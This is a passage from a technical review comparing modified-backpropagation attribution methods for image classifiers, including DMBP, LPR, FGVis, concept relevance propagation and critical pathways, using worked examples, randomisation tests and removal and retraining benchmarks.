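DMBP has the highest average score, 0.42 compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. It has the best result in five of the six columns and beats every other gradient-based method in all six. Its improvement over gradient × input is large and occurs in both networks and both datasets.

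DMBP's lead over Grad-CAM is less secure. It comes mostly from the VOC insertion scores, where DMBP is ahead by 0.22 with VGG-16 and 0.10 with ResNet-50. Four of the six scores in the average are from VOC, and the average mixes two different types of score. On ImageNet alone, Grad-CAM averages 0.515 and DMBP 0.485, because Grad-CAM and FullGrad both score higher than DMBP with VGG-16. With ResNet-50, DMBP leads Grad-CAM by only 0.01 on ImageNet and 0.01 on the complementary score. The table gives no measure of uncertainty, so it is unclear whether such small margins are meaningful.

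Ruiz and colleagues reply that Grad-CAM and FullGrad enlarge information from coarser layers, so their maps can't show the edges and textures that the network uses. DMBP marks these details in their example images. They find that guided backpropagation also gives positive scores to pixels outside the target class, while integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and DeepLIFT mix positive and negative scores. Fine detail is useful if it is correct, but a high insertion score is limited evidence that it is correct.

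The difference in resolution also complicates the comparison, because DMBP scores pixels and Grad-CAM scores positions in the last convolutional layer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) argues that comparisons are fair only at the same layer, and finds that some apparent differences then effectively disappear. If DMBP stopped at the last convolutional layer in ResNet-50, only one masked layer would remain, and its two passes would add up to the gradient times the activation. Summed over channels, this product is the Grad-CAM map, up to a constant factor and before Grad-CAM discards negative values. The two methods therefore differ in how they treat the earlier layers, and a test at several depths could show where the masks begin to help.

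### The last-layer randomisation test

Ruiz and colleagues also ran DMBP through the last-layer randomisation test that guided backpropagation failed. On VOC, the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was 0.02 with VGG-16 and −0.03 with ResNet-50. On ImageNet, it was 0.00 with both networks. The edges in a DMBP map therefore depend on the last layer.

The low correlation after randomisation rules out one serious failure, but a random map would also pass, which was part of Binder and colleagues' criticism of the test. DMBP repeats its search after the weights change, so the low correlation could partly come from an unstable search. A suitable control would compare maps of the unchanged network from slightly different starting masks or slightly altered images. If those maps agreed closely, the low correlation after randomisation would be much better evidence that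 the map depends on the weights.

The test also treats the two passes as one map. The starting masks make DMBP resemble the difference between two guided maps, and guided maps for different outputs of a deep network tend to look alike. Subtraction would remove their shared parts, and the remainder could change completely with the last layer even if each pass hardly changed. Measuring the correlation for each pass would be worthwhile, since Ruiz and colleagues also display the two separately.

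### How much the masks can exaggerate

The search adjusts millions of mask values for each image to minimise a single number. The loss doesn't require neighbouring positions to have similar masks or limit the size of y⁺ and y⁻. In the worked network, minimising the full loss splits an output of 1 into 9.14 in favour and 8.14 against. For −y, which is −1, the same procedure gives 8.14 in favour and 9.14 against. A class the network rejects can therefore have almost as much positive evidence as one it accepts, because the masks select whichever units produce the most extreme totals.

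Maximising y⁺ may also make the map look like the photograph. Without biases, y⁺ is the dot product of the positive pass's gradient and the image, and Zheng and colleagues link this kind of dot product to the clean maps of guided backpropagation. Recognisable edges in the positive pass are therefore weak evidence that the network used them, though the negative pass and the nuisance penalty limit the effect on the combined map.

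Ruiz and colleagues present DMBP's lack of tuning as an advantage over methods that optimise a mask on the image, whose results depend on the type of alteration and on settings for the mask's size and smoothness. DMBP has no such settings and gives all three terms of its loss a weight of 1. However, the starting masks and the number of steps partly serve the same purpose, since a longer search could move further from the two guided passes.

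Information-bottleneck attribution, which Sarpong and Commey credit to Schulz and colleagues, also runs one optimisation per map, but it runs the network on every candidate. It adds noise to intermediate activations and looks for the most noise that still preserves the prediction. DMBP never runs the network with its masks in place. A low loss means that the masked linear functions have extreme totals that nearly add up to the output, but it does not show how the network would respond if the supposed evidence were missing.

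### Later work

No later paper appears to have reused DMBP or tested it independently, so all its scores come from the original study. Ruiz and colleagues published their code and suggested extending the method to other piecewise linear activations, and to smooth ones such as the sigmoid by approximating them with straight segments. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares its own optimised masks on ImageNet with nine other methods, including gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but not DMBP. It cautions against reading its masks, which are compact sets of sufficient evidence, as maps of importance in the classical sense. DMBP's masks lie inside the network instead of on the image, but they are also optimised for their own objective.

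*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) separates positive and negative parts without leaving a remainder. It rewrites a trained network as y = g − h, where g and h are both convex functions, by splitting units until every new unit has only positive incoming weights. The worked network can be rewritten in this spirit with the identity ReLU(u − v) = max(u, v) − v:

g = 3 max(2a + c, b) + 2a,  h = 3b + 2 max(a, b).

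For the image (2, 1), g = 16 and h = 15. The route from a to q now counts towards g because its two negative weights make a positive contribution, and the route from b to p counts towards h. In the on-off solution, DMBP discards both routes as mixed paths.

Multiplying the gradients of g and h by the pixel values gives (16, 0) and (10, 5). Each map is informative by itself, but their difference is (6, −5), the same as gradient × input. An exact split like this can't remove noise from the combined map, because it drops nothing. *Hidden Monotonicity* also reports that models built from the start with monotone or convex parts were easier to interpret than splits of networks trained in the usual way.

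## Backward rules trained by running the masked image through the network

Unlike DMBP, LPR (learning propagation rules) measures how the output changes when the supposed evidence is removed from the image. In *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2020) train a separate backward rule for each image. They turn the resulting map into masks over the pixels, run the masked images through the network and use the change in output to adjust the rule. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) search for the masked image directly. They alter the backward pass only to keep the search from introducing evidence that isn't in the original image.

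### How LPR trains its rule

Each round begins with an ordinary forward pass. In the backward pass, a small module with adjustable numbers replaces the derivative of every ReLU that lies between two convolutions. If s is the signal arriving at a unit and θ is the unit's number, the module passes on

tanh(θ · s).

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. Unlike a DMBP mask, θ can be negative or larger than 1, so the module can reverse or amplify a signal as well as weaken it. Multiplying the signal at the pixels by the image gives a gradient × input map under the new rule. The map is generally not complete, because tanh is nonlinear.

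LPR then rescales this map to the range from 0 to 1, calls the result A, and computes two masks with a sigmoid:

Mᵖ = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−γ(A − α)))

Mⁿ = 1/(1 + e^(−γ(A − β)))

With the published settings (γ = 10, α = 0.75 and β = 0.25), multiplying the image by Mᵖ dims the highest-scored pixel to about 8% of its value and leaves pixels in the lower half of the score range almost unchanged. Mⁿ dims the lowest-scored pixels in the same way.

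The network runs on both masked images. With F for the output of the target class, the sign-aware loss has a positive and a negative term, and a third term penalises the size of the masked areas:

Lᵖ = F(x∘Mᵖ) − F(x)

Lⁿ = F(x) − F(x∘Mⁿ)

Lᵐ = ‖1 − Mᵖ‖₁ + ‖1 − Mⁿ‖₁

L = Lᵖ + Lⁿ + 0.1 Lᵐ

Here ∘ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Dimming the pixels that support the class should lower the output, and dimming those that count against it should raise the output. The original output F(x) cancels from the sum, so the search only increases the difference between the outputs for the two masked images. The size penalty is meant to exclude trivial answers, such as a mask that blacks out the whole image.

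The loss depends on θ through the masks, and the masks depend on a backward pass. By the chain rule,

dL/dθ = (dL/dM) · (dM/dA) · (dA/dθ).

The first factor is an ordinary gradient through the network at the masked image. The last is the derivative of a gradient, so LPR needs software that can compute second-order gradients. In a test on VGG-16, the area under the pixel-removal curve, where lower is better, fell from 0.86 after one iteration to 0.29 after eight and 0.23 after sixty. The weight of the size penalty hardly affected the area, but the steepness γ did. The area was 0.40 for γ = 1, 0.13 for γ = 21 and 0.22 for γ = 60.

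On the worked network, the gradient × input map (6, −5) rescales to (1, 0). The masked images are then about (0.15, 1.00) and (2.00, 0.08), with outputs of −2.0 and 5.6, so Lᵖ + Lⁿ is −7.6. The guided backpropagation map (12, 0) also rescales to (1, 0) and gives the same loss, as does every map that scores pixel 1 higher than pixel 2. With more pixels, the intermediate values matter too, but the loss still stays the same if the map's overall scale changes or a constant is added to every score. The loss therefore doesn't determine which scores are positive and which are negative, because Mⁿ dims the lowest-scoring pixels whether or not their scores are below zero.

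### One factor per channel or one per position

LPR has two versions of the module. The per-channel version has one number for each channel and applies it at every position, while the per-position version has a number for every position in every channel. In VGG-16, which has 12 ReLUs between its 13 convolutional layers, the per-channel version has 3,712 numbers and the per-position version has about 13.4 million. Yang and colleagues use the per-position version in their main experiments because it controls the rule more flexibly, though they report that the per-channel version also improves the results considerably.

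Because of this flexibility, the backward pass may do little to limit where the per-position search ends, although it gives the search a starting point. In the worked network without the tanh, if c stays closed and only a and b are adjusted, the signals at the pixels are 8θ_a − 5θ_b and −5θ_b. Suitable values of θ_a and θ_b can therefore produce any pair of numbers. Large networks leave similar freedom. The first layer of VGG-16 alone has 64 units per position for three colour values. A per-channel factor can't pick out individual pixels in this way because it treats a filter's responses alike across the whole image.

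Yang and colleagues ran into a related limit when their module was a full convolution, which also mixes the channels, and it produced no meaningful map. They suggest that a convolution changes the gradients so much that the map no longer relates to the model. A flexible enough module can satisfy the loss without describing anything the network did with the original image, and it is unclear how close the per-position version comes to doing so.

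### Removal curves and retraining

In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues removed pixels in order of their scores, up to 5% of the image, and recorded how the class activation changed. One curve shows the effect of removing the highest-scored pixels first, and the other shows the effect of removing the lowest-scored first. The curves for the highest-scored pixels are averages over 1,000 random images. The team used MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For ImageNet, they used VGG-16, ResNet-18 and Inception-V3.

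On the digits, all methods did about equally well. On CIFAR-10, LPR had the best curves for both removal orders. On ImageNet, it led by a wide margin when the highest-scored pixels were removed first, and it was the only method for which removing the lowest-scored pixels raised the activation. Without the sign-aware loss, this second advantage shrank considerably, while the highest-first curve improved slightly.

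These curves measure almost exactly what LPR is trained for. The training dims pixels and the test deletes them, but both measure how the same network responds to the same image when high-scored or low-scored pixels are missing. Most of the competing methods don't use such responses.

ROAR, which trains a new network after the removal, is a more independent test. Yang and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with a network of four convolutional layers. The table gives accuracy after retraining, and lower is better. Accuracy on intact images was 80.73%.

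| Pixels removed | Random | Squared SmoothGrad | LPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70.89% | 70.79% | 67.32% |
| 70% | 68.98% | 68.33% | 63.80% |
| 80% | 65.85% | 65.19% | 59.08% |
| 90% | 59.58% | 57.47% | 50.72% |

The new network has different weights, so a pixel pattern that only disrupted the old network should affect the new one less. LPR's lead is therefore better evidence than its removal curves, although it was measured on one small network against one serious competitor.

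A known distortion in ROAR probably works against LPR. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) shows that when ROAR removes the highest scores first, pixels with negative scores survive, and the retrained network learns from any class information they carry. LPR produces many negative scores by design, while Squared SmoothGrad produces none because it averages squared gradients. Even so, LPR left the retrained network with less to learn from than Squared SmoothGrad did.

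### Adversarial evidence

A search over masked images resembles an adversarial attack, which makes tiny, targeted changes to an image until the network misclassifies it. Both use the network's gradient to find pixels that affect the output. Wagner and colleagues use the term "adversarial evidence" for false evidence that the search creates through artefacts in the changed image.

Their method, FGVis, works with the image

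e = m∘x + (1 − m)∘r,

where the mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel and colour, and the reference r is zero, which after normalisation is a uniform grey. One version looks for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the prediction and another for the smallest deletion that changes it. A version they call the generation game starts from the empty reference and adds parts of the image until the network recognises the target class.

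To see how serious the problem was, they asked for explanations of classes that were absent from the image. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they chose the class the network considered least likely and ran the generation game with no limit on mask size. The search succeeded for every image on all four networks tested, even though it could only reveal parts of a picture that did not contain the object. From a photograph of an agama, a lizard, it produced an image that the network classified as a limousine with a probability of 1.

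In a more extreme version of the experiment, reported in the paper's supplement, Wagner and colleagues replaced the photograph with a plain black image, so the search could only choose a value between grey and black for each colour at each pixel. The search still produced all 998 ImageNet classes they tried, on all four networks.

Earlier methods try to avoid such artefacts with coarse or smooth masks, which also remove genuine fine detail. FGVis instead allows the changed image to activate a unit only if the original image did, and no more strongly. If units indicate features such as edges or object parts, the changed image can contain only features that the original has in the same place.

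FGVis applies this limit through the backward pass. With h(x) and h(e) for a ReLU's output on the original and changed images, the signal at the unit becomes

signal × [h(e) ≤ h(x)],

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The ReLU's usual gate for the changed image applies as well. A unit that was inactive for the original therefore never passes a signal: either it is still inactive and its gate is closed, or it has become active and the new condition blocks it. The rule is a fixed backward mask that compares two forward passes, and FGVis recomputes it at every step. It has no settings to tune.

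With the block in place, the rate at which the search produced an absent class fell from 100% to 0.2% on VGG-16 and to zero on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and GoogleNet. For the black image, the rate was at most 0.1%. Wagner and colleagues add that the two remaining cases on VGG-16 had low confidence and that those photographs may have contained some evidence for the class.

The block removes the gradient signal that would push activations past the limit, but activations can still exceed it because the forward pass is unchanged. The block can also discard genuine evidence. Suppose the search dims pixel 2 in the worked network from 1 to 0.5. Unit b weakens and suppresses p less, so the output of p rises from 1 to 1.5. Dimming the pixel has added no false evidence to the image, but p now exceeds its original value, so the rule blocks its signal. This changes the gradient from (3, −5) to (0, −2), which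 understates how strongly pixel 2 counts against the class.

The tests also don't cover deletion, which FGVis uses to make its best-scoring maps. They use the generation game, in which the search must create evidence. The limit allows any reduction in activity, so a scattered pattern of deleted pixels could switch off the units for a class through negative weights, without removing much of what identifies the object. On ResNet-50 the deletion masks do show a regular grid, faintly visible even outside the object, and Wagner and colleagues leave its cause to future work.

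### A decomposition or a changed image

DMBP and LPR both adjust their factors by differentiating a backward pass. DMBP only regroups the terms of one linear function, whereas LPR's loss includes the network's outputs for two images, each computed with the gates that image opens. Only LPR's training therefore accounts for the difference between the original linear function and the network's actual output. At the masked image (0.15, 1.00) in the worked network, for example, the linear function gives −4.5 and the network gives −2.0.

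That is an advantage for LPR if the aim is to learn what the network would do without certain pixels. But its map does not show all of this information, because for the network in the worked example, the loss depends only on which of the two scores is higher.

Training on altered images also exposes the network to unfamiliar inputs, which is a worse problem here than in an ordinary removal test. A removal test applies one procedure to every map, but a search looks through millions of possible alterations for those with the largest effect, and these may be ones that make the network behave oddly. LPR has no equivalent of FGVis's block. A good test would be whether LPR can raise the output for a class absent from the image. If it could do so for "limousine" on the lizard photograph as easily as a search without such a block, its negative scores would mean little.

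The explanation also depends on the value that replaces the masked pixels. Wagner and colleagues chose grey partly because it should give the network little evidence for any class. They checked this with the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is 6.91 when all 1,000 classes are equally likely. Grey gave 6.90 on AlexNet and 6.31 on VGG-16, but 5.09 on ResNet-50 and 4.08 on GoogleNet, so it is not neutral for those last two networks.

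Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that the choice of replacement value matters even for a linear model, y = w·x + b. Setting pixel i to zero lowers the output by w_i x_i, so gradient × input orders the pixels perfectly for the deletion score. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel changes the output by w_i/2 on average. This change does not depend on the pixel's value, so the plain gradient becomes optimal. A rule trained with one replacement value can therefore be excellent for that value and mediocre for another, even when no adversarial evidence is involved.

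### Training on the test metric

FGVis has the lowest (best) deletion score in its comparison on the ImageNet validation set. It scores 0.064 on both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, while the runner-up, RISE, scores 0.108 and 0.098, and Grad-CAM scores 0.123 and 0.109. Wagner and colleagues attribute the result to the fine detail of their masks. But the deletion game that FGVis optimizes searches for a small set of pixels whose replacement with zero lowers the class probability. This is almost exactly what the deletion score measures, so FGVis should score well whenever its optimization succeeds.

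There is a case for optimising explanations for the metric used to judge them. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask why anyone should use a method that does not optimise a metric if that metric measures the quality of an explanation. They acknowledge the worry, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. To test this worry, they searched for the best ranking of the words in film-review sentences, using a network that classifies sentiment. Their target combined how far the prediction falls as the top-ranked words are removed with how closely those words alone reproduce the original prediction.

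The search reached 0.720 on this target, against 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method, and 0.006 for a random order. It also did well on average on other metrics and was competitive in tests with known answers. Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence that the search exploited the model, and concluded that their results largely dispel this concern.

The result may not carry over to images. The sentences had 19 words on average, and the search could only choose their order. A 224 × 224 colour image has about 150,000 values, and LPR and FGVis can dim each one by any amount. Adversarial attacks depend on this kind of freedom, and the black-image experiment shows how much damage it can do.

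A more basic objection is that removal scores depend on how a model treats altered inputs, which can change while its behaviour on ordinary inputs stays the same. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes how manipulating a model's confidence can inflate both of the scores that Zhou and Shah optimised, while preserving the model's original predictions and the explanations. Cai and colleagues cite similar work by Wang and Wang (2024), in which searching for the best score yields removal sequences that change the prediction as much as possible but no longer reflect how the model behaves.

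A good removal score after training on removal is therefore weak evidence of fidelity. It doesn't show that the optimised map is more faithful than one made without access to the test. A poor score would still show that the search had failed, though, and the score also estimates the best that any map could achieve, which helps in judging other maps. In Zhou and Shah's experiment, for instance, LIME reached 90% of what direct optimisation could find.

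Evidence that these rules are faithful to the network has to come from a test that differs from their training. LPR's retraining result partly meets this condition, but LPR had only a modest average in Ruiz and colleagues' comparison, which used their own version of its code. FGVis provides a different kind of evidence because it found small lesions in photographs of the retina. When a detection required a 50% overlap with experts' markings, FGVis found 86% of images with red small dots, the earliest sign of diabetic eye disease, compared with 50% for an earlier method based on activation maps. However, these figures measure only sensitivity, and agreement with experts does not establish agreement with the network.

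In Wagner and colleagues' study, the masks for school buses kept the yellow of the bodywork, while those for minivans mostly kept edges and lost the colour. This suggested that the network relied on colour for school buses but not for minivans. They tested this by swapping the colour channels of whole images without removing any pixels, a small check but the most convincing in the study. Only 8.3% of 42 correctly classified school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of 21 minivans.

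## Masks that keep only one channel or one pathway

An ordinary attribution map adds together the evidence that passed through every filter. It may mark a bird's head as important without showing whether the network responded to a red stripe, a black eye or the shape of the beak. A mask can separate these by setting the backward signal to zero at every channel of a layer except one, so that the map contains only the pixels' contributions through that channel. Keeping selected units in several layers restricts the map to a pathway. These masks are on-off and don't need the long search that DMBP and LPR use, but a person or a ranking has to choose what to keep.

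### Splitting a map by channel

The second layer of the worked network has two units, p and q. If the mask keeps only p, the signal of 3 at p sends 6 to a and −3 to b, and the map for the image (2, 1) is (6, −3). If it keeps only q, the map is (0, −2). The two maps add up to the full map, (6, −5).

This works at any layer that every route has to cross. Once the forward pass has fixed the gates, the scores at the pixels are a linear function M of the signal s at the layer. Let s_k be a copy of s with zeros everywhere except in channel k. Then s = Σ s_k, and therefore

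M(s) = Σ_k M(s_k).

In the first layer, keeping a alone gives (16, 0) and keeping b alone gives (−10, −5), which also add up to (6, −5).

Each of these maps explains a unit that the network really computes. Near this image, p equals x₁ − x₂ and q equals x₂, so (6, −3) and (0, −2) are the pixel contributions to 3p and −2q. The zero for pixel 1 in q's map is correct because pixel 1 raises a and b equally, and these effects cancel at q.

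The single-channel maps no longer sum to the full map if the backward rule is non-linear. For the output y′ = 3p + q, guided backpropagation gives (12, 0) through p alone and (2, 1) through q alone, but (10, 0) through both together. In the joint pass, the signals from p and q partly cancel before the rule sets negative values to zero. Skip connections cause a different problem, since some of the signal bypasses the masked layer and belongs to none of its channels.

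### Concept relevance propagation

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, build this kind of mask into layer-wise relevance propagation. Their method, CRP, passes relevance from unit j to unit i in the layer below by the rule

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) · m_j · R_j,

where z_ij is the amount that unit i adds to the sum z_j. The mask m_j is 1 if unit j belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise, and it applies to every position of the channel. Without the mask, this is the basic LRP rule, which equals gradient × input in a plain ReLU network without biases. CRP therefore gives the maps (6, −3) and (0, −2) for p and q.

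Relevance can pass through any of the channels chosen in a layer (a logical "or"), but it must pass through a chosen channel in every layer where channels were chosen (a logical "and"). Layers with no chosen channels stay unmasked. Choosing a class restricts relevance in the same way, since the backward pass starts at one logit and ignores the rest.

A channel's score is the sum of its relevance. Achtibat and colleagues found that, for a photograph of a dog, a "fur" channel scored higher than an "eye" channel, although the ordinary map made the eye look more important. The eye's relevance was concentrated in a few pixels, which the map coloured strongly, while the fur's relevance was spread thinly over a large area. Summing each channel's relevance within one region of the image shows which channels mattered most there.

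CRP usually combines several LRP rules, and the choice of rules changes the result. The researchers made the LRP maps in their user study with a combination that includes the positive-only z⁺ rule. If the network in the worked example uses that rule below its second layer, the map for p becomes (3, 0). This map still has the right sum, but it no longer shows that pixel 2 counts against p. In a deep network, positive-only rules also push all signals towards one pattern, so maps for different channels may look more alike than the channels themselves are.

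Each backward pass produces the map of one channel. Achtibat and colleagues needed less than a second per image on a Titan RTX graphics card to compute the scores and the maps of the leading channels in VGG-16, and eight seconds to compute the maps of all 512 channels in a layer. Collecting example images for the channels took another 49 minutes, but this has to be done only once per network.

### Finding out what a channel responds to

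A channel map shows where the evidence came from, but not what the channel detects. Researchers usually find that out by collecting the images that activate the channel most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the images in which the channel has the most relevance for the output, because a strong activation may have no effect on later layers. In one layer of a ResNet, a unit's average activation and average relevance had a correlation of only 0.11.

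A channel can get different names depending on whether its example images are chosen by relevance or by activation. The most relevant images for one VGG-16 channel showed the keys of pianos and xylophones, while its most activating images included dogs with bright fur. The researchers crop each example to the area the unit can respond to and black out the parts with little relevance, which makes the common feature easier to see. A person still has to judge what to call that feature.

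Many channels can't be described by a single concept. In a photograph of a safe, the ordinary map highlighted a band across the middle that contained a watermark. The most relevant channels in that band responded to white strokes. A search for other images in which one of these channels, channel 361, had high relevance found similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. But the channel also contributed to "puma" through the animal's whiskers and to "spider web" through the threads. Deleting it to stop the network from relying on watermarks could therefore make the network worse at recognizing pumas.

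Additivity is of limited use here because a mask can separate one channel from another but not two uses of the same channel. In a photograph of a puma with a watermark, the map for channel 361 could mark both the whiskers and the lettering, so it would be wrong to call it the "text" map. Collecting example images separately for each class helps, because it shows each use separately. For instance, one channel's most relevant images came from strawberries, ambulances and hens, which have the colour red in common.

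Conversely, several channels can respond to the same thing. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels that all became active on buttons and keys. Two of them, which preferred round buttons, counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop". A third, which preferred the layout of a keyboard, did the reverse. The channels were therefore not interchangeable, despite their similar activations. But when channels are redundant, a map for one of them shows only part of the evidence for the shared feature.

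Some explanations remained unclear even with examples. For a photograph of a koala, four of the five leading channels highlighted the face, but the researchers couldn't tell what the channels detected there.

Recent work also uses the channel as its unit of explanation. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) arranges an image classifier's evidence in a table with a row for each channel and a column for each image region. A row shows where a channel's evidence lies, as CRP does, and a column shows which channels carry the evidence from a region. In 200 photographs of animals, the ten leading channels of one layer drew 76% of their evidence from the head. Their share from the head exceeded the head's share of the whole pixel map in every photograph, yet some channels carried evidence from both head and body. *LLEXICORP* (2025) uses the channels,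 scores, maps and example images from CRP to produce explanations for end users. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies the same mask to a network that takes DNA sequences, rather than images, as input.

### Testing the channel scores and maps

To check the scores, Achtibat and colleagues ranked the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 for each of 250 photographs. On average, the top 100 channels accounted for 95% of the relevance in favour of the prediction. Setting just the top 20 to zero lowered the network's confidence by 95%. When they started with the lowest-ranked channels, the confidence stayed high until only a few channels were left. These results are good evidence for the ranking, but they do not test whether each channel's map marks the right pixels.

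In a ResNet, a layer's leading channel may be unimportant to the network as a whole if most of the signal bypasses that layer through skip connections. One layer carried over half of the relevance on average, but another carried less than 1% for this reason. Setting every channel in that low-relevance layer to zero left the average confidence above 80%.

The user study tested whether the explanations help people detect a known flaw. Achtibat and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of VGG-16. For the first, they added a thick black border to the training images from 30 classes, so the border became a clue to the class. For the second, they added it to every training image, so it carried no information about the class. On the test images, cropping the border changed the target logit by 31.2% on average in the first network and by 0.3% in the second, so they knew the correct answer to each question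 in the study.

The researchers recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. Each person saw 14 explanations, seven per network, and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction. SHAP, one of the methods, estimates Shapley values by altering groups of pixels.

| Method | Correct answers | Confidence | Perceived clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
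| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP with example images | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

The CRP group did much better than the others, although its members found their explanations the least clear. They were right 89.1% of the time when the border mattered and 72.6% of the time when it did not, compared with 50% for guessing. The integrated gradients group was the most confident but did barely better than guessing.

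The gain can't be credited to the masked backward pass alone. The CRP group saw four channel maps, along with example images and a suggested name for each channel. A program drafted the names, and the researchers refined them where they thought necessary. A name that mentions a border may be enough to answer the question. A comparison group with the same names and examples but an ordinary LRP map would have shown how much the channel maps added. The participants also knew which flaw to look for, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the outcome.

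### Pathways through several layers

A mask that keeps units in several layers at once gives a smaller piece of the map. The network in the worked example has four pathways, each with one unit per layer.

| Units kept | Map | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| a and p | (12, 0) | 12 |
| b and p | (−6, −3) | −9 |
| a and q | (4, 0) | 4 |
| b and q | (−4, −2) | −6 |
| All four units | (6, −5) | 1 |

The four maps add up to the full map only because the table includes every pathway. The first and last pathways together give (8, −2), which lacks the mixed paths. Computing a map for every pathway is impossible in practice because three layers of 512 channels have about 134 million combinations, and each needs its own backward pass. When Achtibat and colleagues trace a channel back to its sources in lower layers, they follow only the few most relevant channels at each step.

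*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) defines the relevance of any single route under LRP rules. It normalises the shares that pass from layer to layer, which requires their totals to be positive. The definition makes the division of relevance among routes exact, but it does not reduce the number of routes.

A pathway map is also harder to interpret than a channel map. Suppose unit p receives 4 from a and −3 from b, so its output is 1, and its share of the logit is 3. The pathway through a and p leaves out the input from b, so its share is 4 × 3 = 12. This map explains a value that no unit in the network has. A pathway may therefore appear strong because the mask removed the input that suppressed it.

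### Choosing the critical units for one image

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, look for one sparse pathway that holds the evidence for a prediction. An existing approach is to prune the network for the image, keeping at most κ units while preserving the output:

minimise the difference between f(x) and f(x; m∘h).

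Here h contains the activations of all the units, and m is 1 for the units that stay and 0 for the rest. Because m acts in the forward pass, removing one unit can activate another. In the worked network, the inputs to p cancel for the image (1, 2), so p is inactive, but removing b raises p to 3. A pruned network can therefore produce the right output through units that were inactive for the original image.

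To show that this can happen on a large scale, Khakzar and colleagues designed a greedy pruning algorithm that preferentially removes active units. When they applied it to VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the units, about 69% of those kept had originally been inactive. Because the algorithm was designed to produce this failure, the result shows only that the failure can occur even when the output is preserved. Distillation-guided routing, a published method that gives each unit an adjustable factor and penalises the total, provides a fairer measure. With all factors starting at 1, about 8% of the units it selected had originally been inactive. This share was higher with random starting values.

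Khakzar and colleagues instead rank the units by their contribution to the output. Their quicker measure estimates the effect of removing a unit from the gradient,

c = |h · ∂y/∂h|.

An inactive unit has h = 0, so its contribution is 0 and it stays out of the pathway. The other measure applies integrated gradients to the units, averaging the gradient over 50 steps as the activations increase from zero. Both measures rank all units in the network together rather than layer by layer.

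As a visual check, the researchers generated images that maximised the output while the network could use only the selected 2% of its units. For a photograph of figs, the contribution-based pathways produced recognisable figs. The pruned pathways mostly produced noise-like images, except those from distillation-guided routing with factors starting at 1.

The two measures can select different pathways. For the image (2, 1), the absolute contributions in the worked network are 16 for a, 15 for b, 3 for p, 2 for q and 0 for c. Keeping the top three units gives the map (6, −3). The published formula for integrated gradients has no absolute value, so b scores −15 and ranks last. Keeping the top two units under that ranking leaves a and p, which give the map (12, 0). A signed ranking tends to leave out units that suppress the output, so its maps can greatly overstate the evidence.

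### From a pathway to a map

To turn a pathway into a map, Khakzar and colleagues freeze every unit outside the pathway at its value for the image. Frozen units pass no gradient, but the sums and gates in the rest of the network do not change. An ordinary backward pass with a mask of 0 at the frozen units therefore gives the gradient of this partly frozen network, which they call the pathway gradient. They display this gradient without multiplying it by the pixel values.

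For the pathway through a and p, freezing b, c and q gives

y = 3(2x₁ − 3) − 2 = 6x₁ − 11.

At x₁ = 2, the output is 12 − 11 = 1, which is correct. The map includes the 12 but omits the −11, which contains everything the frozen units contributed.

Khakzar and colleagues prove that the partly frozen network is linear in some neighbourhood of the image if every unit in the pathway is active, and they argue that its gradient is therefore stable. The proof does not establish how large the neighbourhood is, and the original network is also linear near the image unless some unit's sum is exactly zero. Freezing can shrink the neighbourhood. A unit's gate flips at a distance of |z| / ‖∇z‖ from the image, where z is the unit's sum. In the worked network, the nearest flip is about 0.71 away before freezing. With b, c and q frozen, the sum at p is 2x₁ − 3, and its gate flips at a distance of 0.5.

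The practical tests are more persuasive. On ResNet-50, the method passed the parameter-randomisation test. The table below shows results from ROAR (the retraining test) and from a deletion test that removes the lowest-scored pixels first and measures how much the output changes. Each figure is the area under a curve, and lower is better.

| Method | ROAR, CIFAR-10 | ROAR, Birdsnap | Lowest-first deletion, ImageNet |
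|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 | 0.046 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.702 | 0.243 | 0.044 |
| Gradient × input | 0.723 | 0.242 | 0.043 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 | 0.041 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 | 0.009 |
| Pathway gradient, quick measure | 0.580 | 0.117 | 0.010 |
| Pathway gradient, integrated gradients on units | 0.574 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

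The plain gradient is the closest control because it differs from the pathway gradient only in the mask. The mask improves all three scores by a wide margin and requires one extra pass for the quick measure. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that ranking units works better than ranking pixels because a unit responds to a group of related pixels, whereas removing one pixel from an object has little effect.

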